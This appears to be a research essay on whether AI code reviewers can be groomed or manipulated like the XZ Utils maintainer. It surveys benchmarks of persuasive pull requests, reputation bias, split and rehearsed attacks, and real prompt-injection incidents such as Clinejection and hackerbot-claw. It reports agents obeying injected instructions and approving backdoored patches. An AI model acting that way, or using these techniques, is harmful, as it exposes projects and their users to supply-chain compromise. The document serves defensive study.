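No published study appears to have tested months-long grooming of an AI agent that maintains code. Yang and colleagues used a single planted text, Chen's agents played arithmetic games with a partner that wasn't trying to gain any rights, and the conversations in Geng and colleagues' study lasted ten rounds. The experiments make it plausible that an agent with memory would review a trusted contributor less carefully, but they don't show how large the effect would be or whether it would let a harmful patch through.

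In such a study, an agent could review two years of patches in a few days, though the researchers would also need to simulate the passing of time for any memory that expires. They could give the same flawed patch to two copies of the agent, one with a history of good patches from the same contributor and one without, and compare how often each copy caught the flaw.

### Instruction files in the repository

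Many projects keep files, often named AGENTS.md, that tell AI agents how to work on the code. An agent reads these files at the start of a task, so a change to one line can affect every later review until somebody edits the line again.

A patient contributor could change these files gradually. They might tell the reviewer in one edit not to comment on generated files, and in another to ignore damaged test data because the damage is deliberate. Both instructions would be reasonable in a compression library, but the XZ backdoor was hidden in this kind of test data. Tan's July 2023 change to Google's automated tests made a similar exception.

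Normally, a contributor would have to persuade somebody to merge such an edit before it took effect. But GitHub (2026) announced that, since July 2026, Copilot's reviewer has read its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change instead of the branch it would merge into. GitHub's guide to customising reviews explains that this lets people test new instructions before merging them. It also means that a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. If the rule also covers changes from outside contributors, someone with no standing in the project could do this without slowly building trust first. The edit would at least be visible in the pull request to anyone who looked.

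Some agents can also edit their own instructions. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) cites an attack in which external messages led OpenClaw agents to write harmful instructions into their own AGENTS.md files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts the files that shape an OpenClaw agent over time by whether they define its skills, identity or knowledge. Skill files need the most care because they can contain programs that run on the owner's computer without the model inspecting them.

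Instruction files are the easiest of the six places to inspect, since the project's history records who changed each line and a maintainer can undo any change. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has an experimental option to also keep Copilot's memory of a project in a file inside the repository. Maintainers could then review changes to the memory as they review code, though a contributor could also propose changes to it.

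### The public record

An AI reviewer without memory can still look up a contributor's merged patches, past reviews and profile. This changes the result of the first thought experiment, because the agent finds two years of good work each time it looks and may reach the same conclusion that the other agent had saved in its note. The contributor writes most of this record, it lasts indefinitely, and no maintainer can reset it.

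Whether AI reviewers give weight to such a record is unclear. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) varied only the author information on scientific papers and found that AI reviewers strongly favoured papers from highly ranked institutions. Authors' seniority and past publications also affected the reviewers' judgements, and could change the decision on borderline papers. However, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no such effect in two other models. One of them gave papers an average score of 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones. The supposed authors also did not affect how often either model found errors.

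An AI code reviewer may respond to similar cues. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes how an AI judge can trust code more when a comment implies that an expert wrote it, and can be more sceptical when a comment says "I'm new to coding". Such comments are framing, because they work in a single message. To measure the effect of a long record, researchers could keep the code the same and change only the contributor's history. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses a simpler version of this design, labelling one answer as from a trusted source and the other as anonymous.

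A maintainer can't erase a contributor's public record but can hide it from the agent, for example by removing names and links to past work before a review. The agent would then also miss useful warnings, such as that the account is only two days old.

### Later training on the project's data

The weights stay fixed only until the developer trains the model again. If a company trained an AI reviewer on a project's past decisions, the model could learn from the contributor's honest patches. A reviewer trained in January 2024 to predict which changes XZ Utils would accept might well have learned that Tan's name was a good sign, because Collin had been merging Tan's work for almost two years. This would not be data poisoning in the usual sense, since nobody had altered the examples and the patches were good.

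This route is speculative, and none of the experiments above tests it. In a general model trained on millions of projects, one contributor's few hundred patches would probably have little effect. The risk is greater for a model that a company tunes on a single project, especially if the training data include contributors' names. Trust stored in weights would also be the hardest to find, because it isn't written down anywhere a maintainer could read. A maintainer could submit the same patch under different names and compare the reviews. If the name made a difference, the maintainer could return to an earlier model or have the developer retrain it without names.

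### The human owner

The person who sets an AI agent's permissions can come to trust a contributor more, even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose a maintainer reads every review the agent writes for a contributor, and for six months the agent approves the patches and nothing goes wrong. The maintainer might reasonably start to skim the reviews, then let the agent merge that contributor's smaller changes, and finally let it merge all of them. Each step saves time and is supported by a good record, but that record was made while a person was still checking.

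No study cited here measures whether owners' habits change in this way, but the pattern would fit the decline in review comments that *Comprehension Audits* found in AI research projects. The contributor needn't influence the agent, because good patches get good reviews, and these make the owner trust both the contributor and the agent.

The permissions are easy to inspect and take a minute to change. The owner's confidence in a contributor is harder to reset, because nobody can delete it like a stored note. An AI reviewer with no memory could have read every patch Tan sent to XZ without coming to trust Tan, and Collin could still have given Tan release rights.

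## How AI reviewers respond to manipulative pull requests

If one well-written description can get an AI reviewer to approve a harmful patch, an attacker doesn't need to spend months building trust. Several research groups tested this in 2026. In the main test, the strongest models refused most of the harmful patches, while weaker ones approved most of them when the description claimed that someone had already agreed to the change. Most reported attacks on agents in real projects have used prompt injection, and the damage has depended on both the agent's permissions and whether it followed the injected instructions.

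### Pull requests that undo security fixes

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) started with 150 real code changes that had fixed publicly known security holes. They reversed each change, so that merging the result would reopen the hole, and had language models write 15 different persuasive descriptions for it, which gave 2,250 pull requests. To focus on difficult cases, they showed all of these to two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, and kept the 1,062 that at least one model approved.

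Eight AI agents then reviewed these pull requests on a private code-hosting server. They could read the project's files, search its code and look at its recent pull requests, but Melo and colleagues had condensed the history so that the agents couldn't look up the original fix. Each agent had instructions to review the pull request and approve or decline it, with no mention of security. Approving a pull request also merged it, so the agents were working as co-maintainers.

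Melo and colleagues report two results for each agent. The refusal rate is the share of these harmful pull requests that the agent turned down for any reason. The security reason rate counts only refusals in which the agent identified the security problem. Another language model classified the refusals, and the researchers spot-checked its classifications. The reason for a refusal matters because a contributor can answer an objection about missing tests by adding tests, without fixing the security problem.

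The agents using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 refused more than about 70% of the pull requests under every kind of description. The other five agents (using Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast) refused fewer than 40% when the description claimed that the change carried out an approved decision, fixed a bug that didn't exist, or kept the software compatible with another program.

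Even the best agents often refused without giving the right reason. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both had security reason rates above 80% for SQL injection, but only 30% and 20%, respectively, for flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Strict grading explains part of the low rates for memory flaws, because agents often described the error correctly without saying how an attacker could exploit it. A maintainer who read such a review would still learn what was wrong with the code.

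The 15 descriptions fall into four groups, which differ mainly in how easily a reviewer could check the claim.

| What the description relies on | Number of versions | Typical claim | How the agents responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change itself | 4 | This only tidies the code | Often noticed that the claim didn't match the change |
| The rest of the project | 3 | Another part of the code already makes this check | Weaker agents often repeated the claim without testing it |
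| Something outside the project | 4 | Somebody has already approved this | Weaker agents often deferred to it |
| Emotion or limited attention | 4 | Customers are suffering while they wait | Varied greatly between models |

Claims of earlier approval worked well because the agents had no way to check them. GLM-5 also did worst on these claims. Of the changes it approved with such a claim, it refused more than 80% when they came with a different description. It once rejected a change for "removing critical security features under false pretenses", then approved the same code because it "correctly implements the cleanup". The agents saw each pull request only once, so chance explains some of these reversals, but probably not most.

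Urgency had less predictable effects. Grok Code Fast refused 10% of the pull requests that appealed to the agent's emotions, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned for longer and refused 80%. Grok Code Fast and GPT-5.4-nano also tended to treat a statement that another AI agent had written the code as a sign that the code was harmless, whereas the practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey trusted AI-written code less.

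Taking more steps didn't reliably make an agent harder to fool. GPT-5.5 investigated more than most, but DeepSeek V4-Flash typically took the most steps and was among the weaker five. Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 with roughly as many steps as Grok Code Fast. Melo and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to compare the author's claims with the available evidence, which the weaker agents often didn't do.

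Opus 4.7 explicitly called the pull request manipulative in about a quarter of its reviews, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. Such a warning gives the maintainer a reason to examine everything else that account has sent. Without one, a refusal looks like routine feedback, and the contributor can return next week with another patch.

#### How far to trust the refusal rates

The filtering makes the refusal rates lower than they would have been on the full set, because Melo and colleagues left out the 1,188 pull requests that both small models had refused. An agent that refused 70% of the remaining 1,062 would have refused about 86% of the original 2,250 if it had also refused all the easier ones that were left out.

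The filtering was also unfair to the two small models used for it, which were among the eight that Melo and colleagues later compared. Every pull request in the final set had already fooled at least one of them, so their refusal rates on that set could not have averaged more than 50% in the filtering round. But Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Grok Code Fast had no part in the filtering and still did much worse than the top three, so the filtering alone did not create the gap between strong and weak models.

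Other features of the test could make the agents look better than they are. The security holes were public, so a model may have seen the original fix during training. The test also had no honest pull requests, so an agent that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate even though it would be useless to a project. The security reason rate only partly corrects for this, since an agent could still raise false alarms about honest work.

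Melo and colleagues report no human baseline, so their results can't show whether even the weakest agent is easier to fool than a tired volunteer. A volunteer might also believe a claim that a colleague had approved the change last month.

### What a model makes of the author

The agents in that test knew nothing about the contributor's reputation. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied that reputation in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, changing the text around the code but not the code itself. The code included 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++, the repaired version of each, and 2,212 vulnerable pieces of Java and Python.

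The researchers wrote reassuring and alarming versions of who had supposedly written the code, how the instructions described the task, and what an earlier automated check had supposedly concluded. For each, they measured the difference in the share of flaws a model found between the two versions, as a percentage of the share it found with neutral instructions. The average effect was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier check and 18.4% for the author. For a model that found 80 of 100 flaws with neutral instructions, an effect of 33.2% would mean a difference of about 27 flaws.

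Shahriar and colleagues call the first of these the framing effect, but it concerns the reviewer's instructions, which a project's maintainer normally writes. The author test is more relevant to reputation. One version described the author as either a long-time contributor with thousands of merged patches or a first-time contributor with none. The table shows how many more C and C++ flaws each model found when the author was described as a first-time contributor. The other columns show the results of a simulated attack.

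| Model | Extra flaws found in the newcomer's code (percentage points) | Detections lost to misleading details | Detections lost despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 46 | 97% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 26 | 75% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 93% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 93% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 11 | 89% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 45% | 6% |
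| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 16% | 25% |

On average, the author's record made a large difference to the verdicts of the five open models and almost none to those of the three commercial ones. These averages don't show some changes in individual verdicts. For example, GPT-5.2 found 15 flaws only when the author was a newcomer and 11 others only when the author was a long-time contributor.

An attacker who has built up a good record benefits only if a model examines their code less carefully than it would examine anonymous code. That effect was smaller than the table's gap between the long-time contributor and the newcomer. The open models treated the long-time contributor's code much as they treated code with no named author, and much of the gap came from treating the newcomer more strictly. For Mistral, about 10 of the 26 points came from treating the long-time contributor more leniently than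 an unnamed author, and 15 from treating the newcomer more strictly. The newcomer's description also mentioned an earlier contribution that a project had rejected as inefficient, so the test can't separate the effect of inexperience from that of a bad record.

In the simulated attack, Shahriar and colleagues surrounded vulnerable code with false details about its author and earlier checks, along with a reminder of the benefits of recognising safe code. They then took the flaws each model had found without this text and counted how many it now called safe. A warning that the surrounding text might be misleading helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini a great deal. Most of the open models were still easy to fool, and Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse with the warning than without it.

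These losses are less serious than they look, because the models weren't good at the task to begin with and many of the lost detections were probably lucky guesses. Half of the C and C++ pieces were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the pieces the models flagged were vulnerable, which is about what random flagging would achieve. When reassuring text reduced the number of flaws a model found, it also reduced false alarms by almost the same amount. The text made the model less likely to flag code in general, but didn't change how well it could tell safe code from vulnerable code.

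The models also had to judge each piece of code in isolation and explain the verdict in at most ten words. A review agent that can search the whole project should be harder to mislead. The models had no history with the code's author, so the experiment tested the effect of a single claim about reputation, not of an attacker slowly building trust in an agent's memory.

### Attackers who try more than once

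Both studies gave the attacker one attempt at each review. A refusal rate of 70% would protect a project poorly against someone who could keep sending different flawed patches. If each patch had an independent 30% chance of approval, an attacker who sent five would have an 83% chance of getting at least one approved.

A patient contributor can also split a harmful change across several pull requests. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 attacks on ten real projects. Nearly all of the attacks were a series of two or three pull requests that did harm only when combined. They tested GitHub Copilot's reviewer, Claude Code and the open source OpenCodeReview on these attacks, in six combinations of tool and model.

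Dividing an attack into parts changed detection by at most five percentage points. Surrounding the parts with honest work mattered more. The reviewers detected 50% to 60% of the attacks when they examined one pull request at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they examined 24 together. Giving reviewers more of a project's recent work, a seemingly obvious defence against a slow attack, made them worse at detection in this test. The harmful lines were surrounded by far more sound code, much as Jia Tan's eight malicious commits were among hundreds of good ones.

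When AI reviewers explain their decisions, the explanations can help attackers revise their pull requests. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* that attackers who responded to a reviewer's objections succeeded more often than those who changed only the wording, even against the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

An attacker may not need to make these attempts in public. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that crude appeals to authority could backfire, but an attacker able to rehearse on a private copy of the reviewer got 32 of 33 reintroduced flaws approved. Attackers can rehearse because many projects use the same few commercial reviewers, which anyone can install, whereas nobody can practise on a copy of a human maintainer. A reviewer's score against single-attempt attacks may therefore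 be a poor measure of how well it resists a determined attacker, who can discard every failed version before submitting anything to the project.

### Attacks on agents in real projects

#### A reviewer that refused

For about ten days in February and early March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for badly configured automation and attacked what it found. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned open source projects about the campaign on 1 March. The most complete report is *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), published by StepSecurity, which sells protection for this kind of automation.

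Sharma describes attacks on seven projects. Only the attack on ambient-code/platform targeted an AI reviewer. The attacker's account opened two pull requests that replaced the project's instruction file for AI agents. The new text contained instructions for the reviewer to make an unauthorised change and post a false approval. The second pull request disguised them as ordinary review policy. The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, loaded the altered file as if it were the project's own. It recognised the attack both times, refused to follow the instructions and posted a public warning. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

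The automation that ran the reviewer had permission to change the project's code, and any GitHub user could start it. The reviewer's own tools, though, only let it read pull requests, list issues and post comments. If the attack had worked, the reviewer could have posted the false approval but couldn't have changed the code. Sharma's summary calls the model's detection the only defence that held during the campaign, but the limits on its tools would have prevented the more serious harm anyway.

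The account did far more damage where it didn't have to persuade an AI. By Sharma's most cautious count, it ran its own code in at least four of the seven projects, because their automation used content from strangers' pull requests without checking it. It stole an access token from Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used the token to take over the repository and delete years of releases.

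#### An agent that obeyed

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open source AI coding tool with more than five million installations, added an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening a report. Security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw in this setup, which he describes in *Clinejection*. He tested a prompt injection in the title of a report on his own copy of the project, and the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, followed the injected instructions every time.

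According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent could read the code and write to bug reports, but not change the project. These are the formal rights of a triager, but the agent could also run commands, and it shared a store of temporary files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. A stranger could therefore use the agent to plant files there, wait for the release process to load them, and steal its publishing credentials.

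Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within half an hour. But the company deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the agent software that MJ Rathbun ran on. That version was available for about eight hours and reached roughly 4,000 developers' systems, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. The rest of the package was unchanged, and Cline says it contained no malicious code.

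The thief probably got the token through the agent, but no published record proves it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test reports that a suspected attacker opened and closed on Cline's repository on 31 January. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly release process from that day on. He calls the agent the most obvious way in, but accepts that the attacker might have used another.

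The Next Web argues that the different outcomes at Cline and ambient-code show that the model's defences are inconsistent. That may be right, but the two cases involved different Claude models and different requests. The ambient-code attacker asked for something openly dishonest, while the instruction in Khan's tests looked like a routine technical step. It is also unclear whether Sonnet 4.6 would have refused Khan's instruction. The difference in permissions is clearer, since ambient-code could have survived a mistake by its reviewer with little harm, while Cline's setup turned one mistake into a possible route to its users' machines.

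#### Attackers who are testing agents

Microsoft (2026) reports seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI agents from several companies. In one case, somebody disguised harmful instructions as a feature request on a copy of a large documentation project. An AI agent that could search and read the project's files and open pull requests followed the instructions. It added code designed to steal the login sessions of visitors to the documentation site. A person or another system still had to merge the change before it could affect visitors. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which instructions worked before trying them elsewhere, so this may be a case of rehearsal outside a laboratory.

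AWS goes further, saying that attackers are now "writing malware for AI reviewers to approve", but its report has weaker support for this than for its findings about stolen maintainer accounts. AWS expects hidden instructions to become more common in malicious packages, but it names no reviewer that they have fooled, so readers can't examine how a reviewer responded or what permissions it had. Wes makes a similar point about the North Korean group in the AWS report, and says that nobody knows how often text in a malicious package has changed a reviewer's verdict.

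Public cases are a poor guide to that number, because if a reviewer believed a persuasive description, the project would merge the pull request like any other and have no obvious reason to look at it again.

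## Whether AI maintainers are easier to groom than people

Nobody has published an experiment that tests people and AI agents against the same long campaign, so comparisons have to rely on shorter tests and on cases such as XZ Utils. The arguments on each side mostly concern different weaknesses, so an agent could be harder to wear down than Lasse Collin was but easier to deceive.

### Why an agent could be harder to groom

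An agent doesn't get tired, so it can answer the hundredth complaint as carefully as the first, whereas each one cost Collin time and energy. But models can give way to repetition too. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an old model, by repeating the same pressure for ten turns after it had made a correct medical decision. Simple disagreement changed the answer in 22.7% of cases, usually only briefly. Across the different kinds of pressure, the first change typically came around the fourth to sixth turn.

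Newer models seem to resist repetition better, at least when they have a clear rule to follow. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. In 1,260 conversations without valid verification, repeating the demand never worked. In a separate test on exam-style questions, agents were most likely to give way at the first challenge, and stronger wording made two GPT-6 models less likely to give way. These conversations lasted only a few turns, while a trust-building attack can involve two years of emails.

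An agent also doesn't need help with its workload. Collin shared control of XZ partly because he couldn't keep up with the work. The agent's owner may still want a human colleague for whatever the agent can't do, so this advantage applies only to decisions the agent makes itself.

It is less clear that an agent is immune to guilt. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent called Ash that had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted the names from its stored memory, showed what it had removed, and eventually agreed to leave the chat server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept answering whenever someone new wrote to it. Ash behaved much as a guilty person might, whatever was happening inside the model. The pressure did not make Ash delete its whole memory file,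 which it refused to do. The pressure also relied on a justified complaint, and many of the complaints about XZ were justified too.

An agent can read every file, including test data and release archives that a volunteer has no time to open. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by the model Claude Mythos Preview, according to LWN's *Firefox*. Nobody had disguised those flaws to fool a reviewer, and a model can read a planted backdoor without recognising it. Still, an agent might catch a backdoor in a file that a volunteer would never open.

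Finally, an agent can judge each change with no memory of the contributor, whereas Collin could not have forgotten two years of help from Jia Tan. This is the agent's clearest advantage against grooming, but it holds only if the agent keeps no notes on contributors and can't look up their past work.

### Why an agent could be easier to groom

An attacker can practice on a copy of the agent. The copy may be inexact, because a project can give its agent private instructions and the supplier may change the model at any time. But the attacker only needs an approach that works on most versions, and can test approaches without the project seeing the ones that fail. A human maintainer would see each attempt, and would usually turn hostile by the third.

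A way of presenting harmful code that gets past one agent may also work on every project that uses the same model. The code itself would often have to change, since a backdoor made for a compression library is useless in a website framework. The emails to Collin, by contrast, exploited one man's exhaustion and might have achieved nothing with a maintainer who had more time.

Reviewing agents and human maintainers both have to read hostile text as part of the job, and people fall for it too, as the axios maintainer did when he joined a staged video meeting. But a person is unlikely to mistake a sentence in a bug report for an order from an employer. In Adnan Khan's tests of Cline's setup, the agent made this mistake every time.

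Agents can also trust a claim too much without mistaking it for an order. In the study by Basta and colleagues, citing a textbook that the agent couldn't consult made five of the seven models more likely to change an answer. Four also became worse at telling a valid correction from a false one. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that the newest models are less likely to agree with whatever a user says. It also cites an experiment in which an agent assessing sales leads nearly always accepted the claims of a sales representative with a stake in the outcome over the company's own records.

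An agent knows little about people beyond the written record. Collin knew little more about Tan, whom he had apparently never met. Still, a person can ask a friend in another project about a newcomer, or notice that the newcomer's replies sound odd, as Fedora's installer team eventually did. This gives people the largest advantage over agents in projects whose developers know each other, and the smallest in small projects like XZ.

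The agent also faces no personal consequences for letting in a backdoor. A human maintainer may lose colleagues' respect, which is a good reason to check code carefully. But Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens exploited that same sense of responsibility in Collin. This difference probably doesn't make either agents or people much easier to groom.

### Reviewers that miss the same changes

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of bad changes. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of bad changes get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same changes, 20% get through, as many as with one reviewer.

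The same arithmetic applies across projects. If 100 projects had independent reviewers with this miss rate, a typical bad change would get past about 20 of them. If all 100 used identical reviewers that always gave the same verdict, the change would get past all or none, and an attacker who had rehearsed would submit only a change that got past all of them.

Different models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two reviewers make the same mistake. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of bad changes, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

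*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both miss 20%, this comes to 4% plus 16% times *ρ*. The table applies it to correlations that researchers measured on other tasks.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Bad changes that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4.0% |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Average pair from a panel of nine models | 0.39 | 10.2% |
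| Identical reviewers | 1 | 20.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two family figures by reading the internal activity of 15 open models as they judged whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false statement. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

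The panel figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine votes contain about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item.

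For three or more reviewers, the correlation between pairs isn't enough to work out how often all of them fail. Three reviewers that each miss 20% of bad changes, with a correlation of 0.39 between each pair, could all miss the same bad change anywhere from 0.5% to 10.2% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures joint failure directly. In one test, all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. On a set of coding tasks, all the models failed the same 7.9%.

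People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Kohli's measure gave human annotators the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. None of these comparisons involved reviewing code, and human reviewers can share blind spots too. A group of Linux storage developers reports on its blog that two of its members reviewed code for the disk service UDisks and both overlooked missing permission checks, which led to two security reports in February (storaged, 2026).

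Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so the number they share may still fall.

A second model can still be useful. The security company SRLabs found that different models caught different classes of vulnerability in two codebases, and that even a much smaller model added coverage. Both findings can be true, since two models may notice different ordinary mistakes and still accept the same well-disguised change, and an attacker needs only one such change.

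### How well models find hidden backdoors

The 20% miss rate was only an example. In published tests from 2025 and 2026, models missed considerably more of the backdoors in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that users run.

| System | What it examined | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Whole compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Whole compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
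| GPT-5 mini | Changes between compiled versions | 64% | About 4% |
| LILY, which uses no language model | Individual commits | 90% | 0.2% |
| LILY | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |

The top two rows are from Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a public ranking based on 33 tasks. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open source server programs without heavily disguising them. They gave agents reverse-engineering tools but no source code. Across the models they tested, 28% of checks on clean programs produced a false alarm.

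In one of these tests, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that ran an attacker's commands, but concluded that it was probably the program's normal script feature without checking where the commands came from. A model can therefore miss a backdoor that resembles one of the program's intended features, even after finding the relevant code.

In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues inserted three kinds of malware into six programs and compared successive versions. When GPT-5 mini flagged an update as malicious, it was right 98% of the time. But the test contained three malicious updates for every clean one, and the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If only one in 10,000 real releases were malicious, the same system would raise about 400 false alarms and have a 64% chance of catching the malicious release.

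Source code is easier to read, but models still misjudge it. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a sample of short packages, ten malicious and 93 safe. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. In a larger test, they recognised familiar patterns of harmful code better than behaviour that depended on context or the author's intent.

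LILY, a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs and looks for unusual new requests to the operating system. It was tested on different backdoors, so its results aren't directly comparable with the models', but it shows that running a program can also expose a backdoor. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than the older ones in the table, but none of these tests includes them.

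### Replaying the XZ attack

Suppose Collin had worked with a capable late-2026 AI agent from the start. As an AI reviewer, the agent would comment on every proposed change, while Collin kept control of merging, releases and access. As an AI co-maintainer, it could also merge changes, publish releases and manage access itself.

#### The pressure emails

An AI reviewer would have helped here even without detecting the attack. Kumar complained that patches waited for years, and prompt reviews would have weakened that complaint. Tan also became useful partly by reviewing other people's patches, so Collin would have had less reason to rely on a stranger. Collin would still have had to read the emails, including the question about the neglected Java version.

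An AI co-maintainer could have merged Tan's sound patches the same day, and the strangers would probably have achieved little by repeating their complaint to it. The number of people complaining might have mattered more. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which studied moral questions, found that stronger models mostly held their position until everyone else disagreed, and often held it even then. A few invented people can easily look unanimous on a quiet mailing list.

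#### The request for access

The AI reviewer would have had no say in whether Tan became a maintainer. If Collin had asked for its opinion, it could only have reported, correctly, that Tan's work was good.

An AI co-maintainer would have had to decide whether to give Tan release rights. Five of the seven models in the customer-support test never changed an account without valid verification, but they had a system message that showed whether the user had passed. Maintainers get no such message about a contributor's intentions. If the rule for granting release rights had required a year of accepted patches, Tan would have met it, and an obedient agent would have granted them. A rule against ever granting release rights would have stopped Tan, but a person would have had to write that rule and stick to it.

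#### The binary test files

By 23 February 2024 Tan could commit without approval, so an optional reviewer would have seen the test files only after they were committed. That reviewer could easily have accepted the repository's old explanation for why such files had no readable source, just as Opus 4.6 accepted the script feature.

Freund noted in his report that no test in version 5.6.0 used the files. An agent that looked for the matching test would have found none, and if its approval was required, it could have held up the change until Tan supplied one. Tan could have written a plausible test, so this would have delayed the attack more than prevented it. An AI co-maintainer with equal rights would have had the same clue, but Tan wouldn't have needed its approval.

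#### The altered archive

An AI reviewer that read only proposed changes would have missed the trigger, because Tan put it in the release archive without proposing it. With access to the archive, the reviewer would have had a real chance of catching it. Udeshi and colleagues compared the compiled library from the backdoored version 5.6.0 with an earlier one. GPT-5 flagged the update as malicious, whether it used its own summaries of the changes or GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini cleared the update when it used its own summaries. The backdoor had been widely known for over a year by then, so both models' training data may have included accounts of it.

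A simpler check would also have worked. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that limits which files each stage of a build may open. Given a rule that compiling shouldn't open test files, Foreman flagged exactly the two test files that contained the backdoor. Its developers knew what they were looking for, but the rule is sensible for most projects and doesn't depend on whether anyone trusted Tan.

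An AI co-maintainer could have stopped this version of the attack by building every release itself, directly from the repository. Tan would then have had to either put the trigger in the repository, where others could see it, or tamper with the release process. If the agent had let Tan take over the releases, as Collin did, it couldn't have stopped Tan from adding the trigger to a release archive.

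#### Urging distributions to update

No XZ maintainer, human or AI, could have controlled what Debian or Fedora did. An AI co-maintainer might still have helped by investigating the Valgrind errors independently and finding that Tan's explanation of them was false. Or it might have accepted that explanation, which came from a colleague and sounded technical.

An agent at the distribution could have made things worse. Tan asked the distribution to adopt 5.6.1 as a fix for errors that users had really seen. In the tests by Melo and colleagues, weaker agents often accepted such claims even when the bug was invented. Freund published his warning 34 days after the first backdoored release, and stable systems escaped because distributions are slow to adopt new versions. Agents that adopted each version within hours would have removed much of that protection.

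### Whether the owner becomes the target

In this replay, the agent makes the most difference when it saves Collin work or builds the releases, and the least in deciding whether to trust Tan. If that decision stays with a person, a patient attacker has good reason to concentrate on that person.

The Ash case shows how much an agent's resistance to manipulation depends on its owner. After Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave the server, its owner told Ash that the server was Ash's and to remove anyone who wanted Ash gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. The owner protected Ash from manipulation in this case, but a deceived owner could just as quickly have told it to trust the wrong person.

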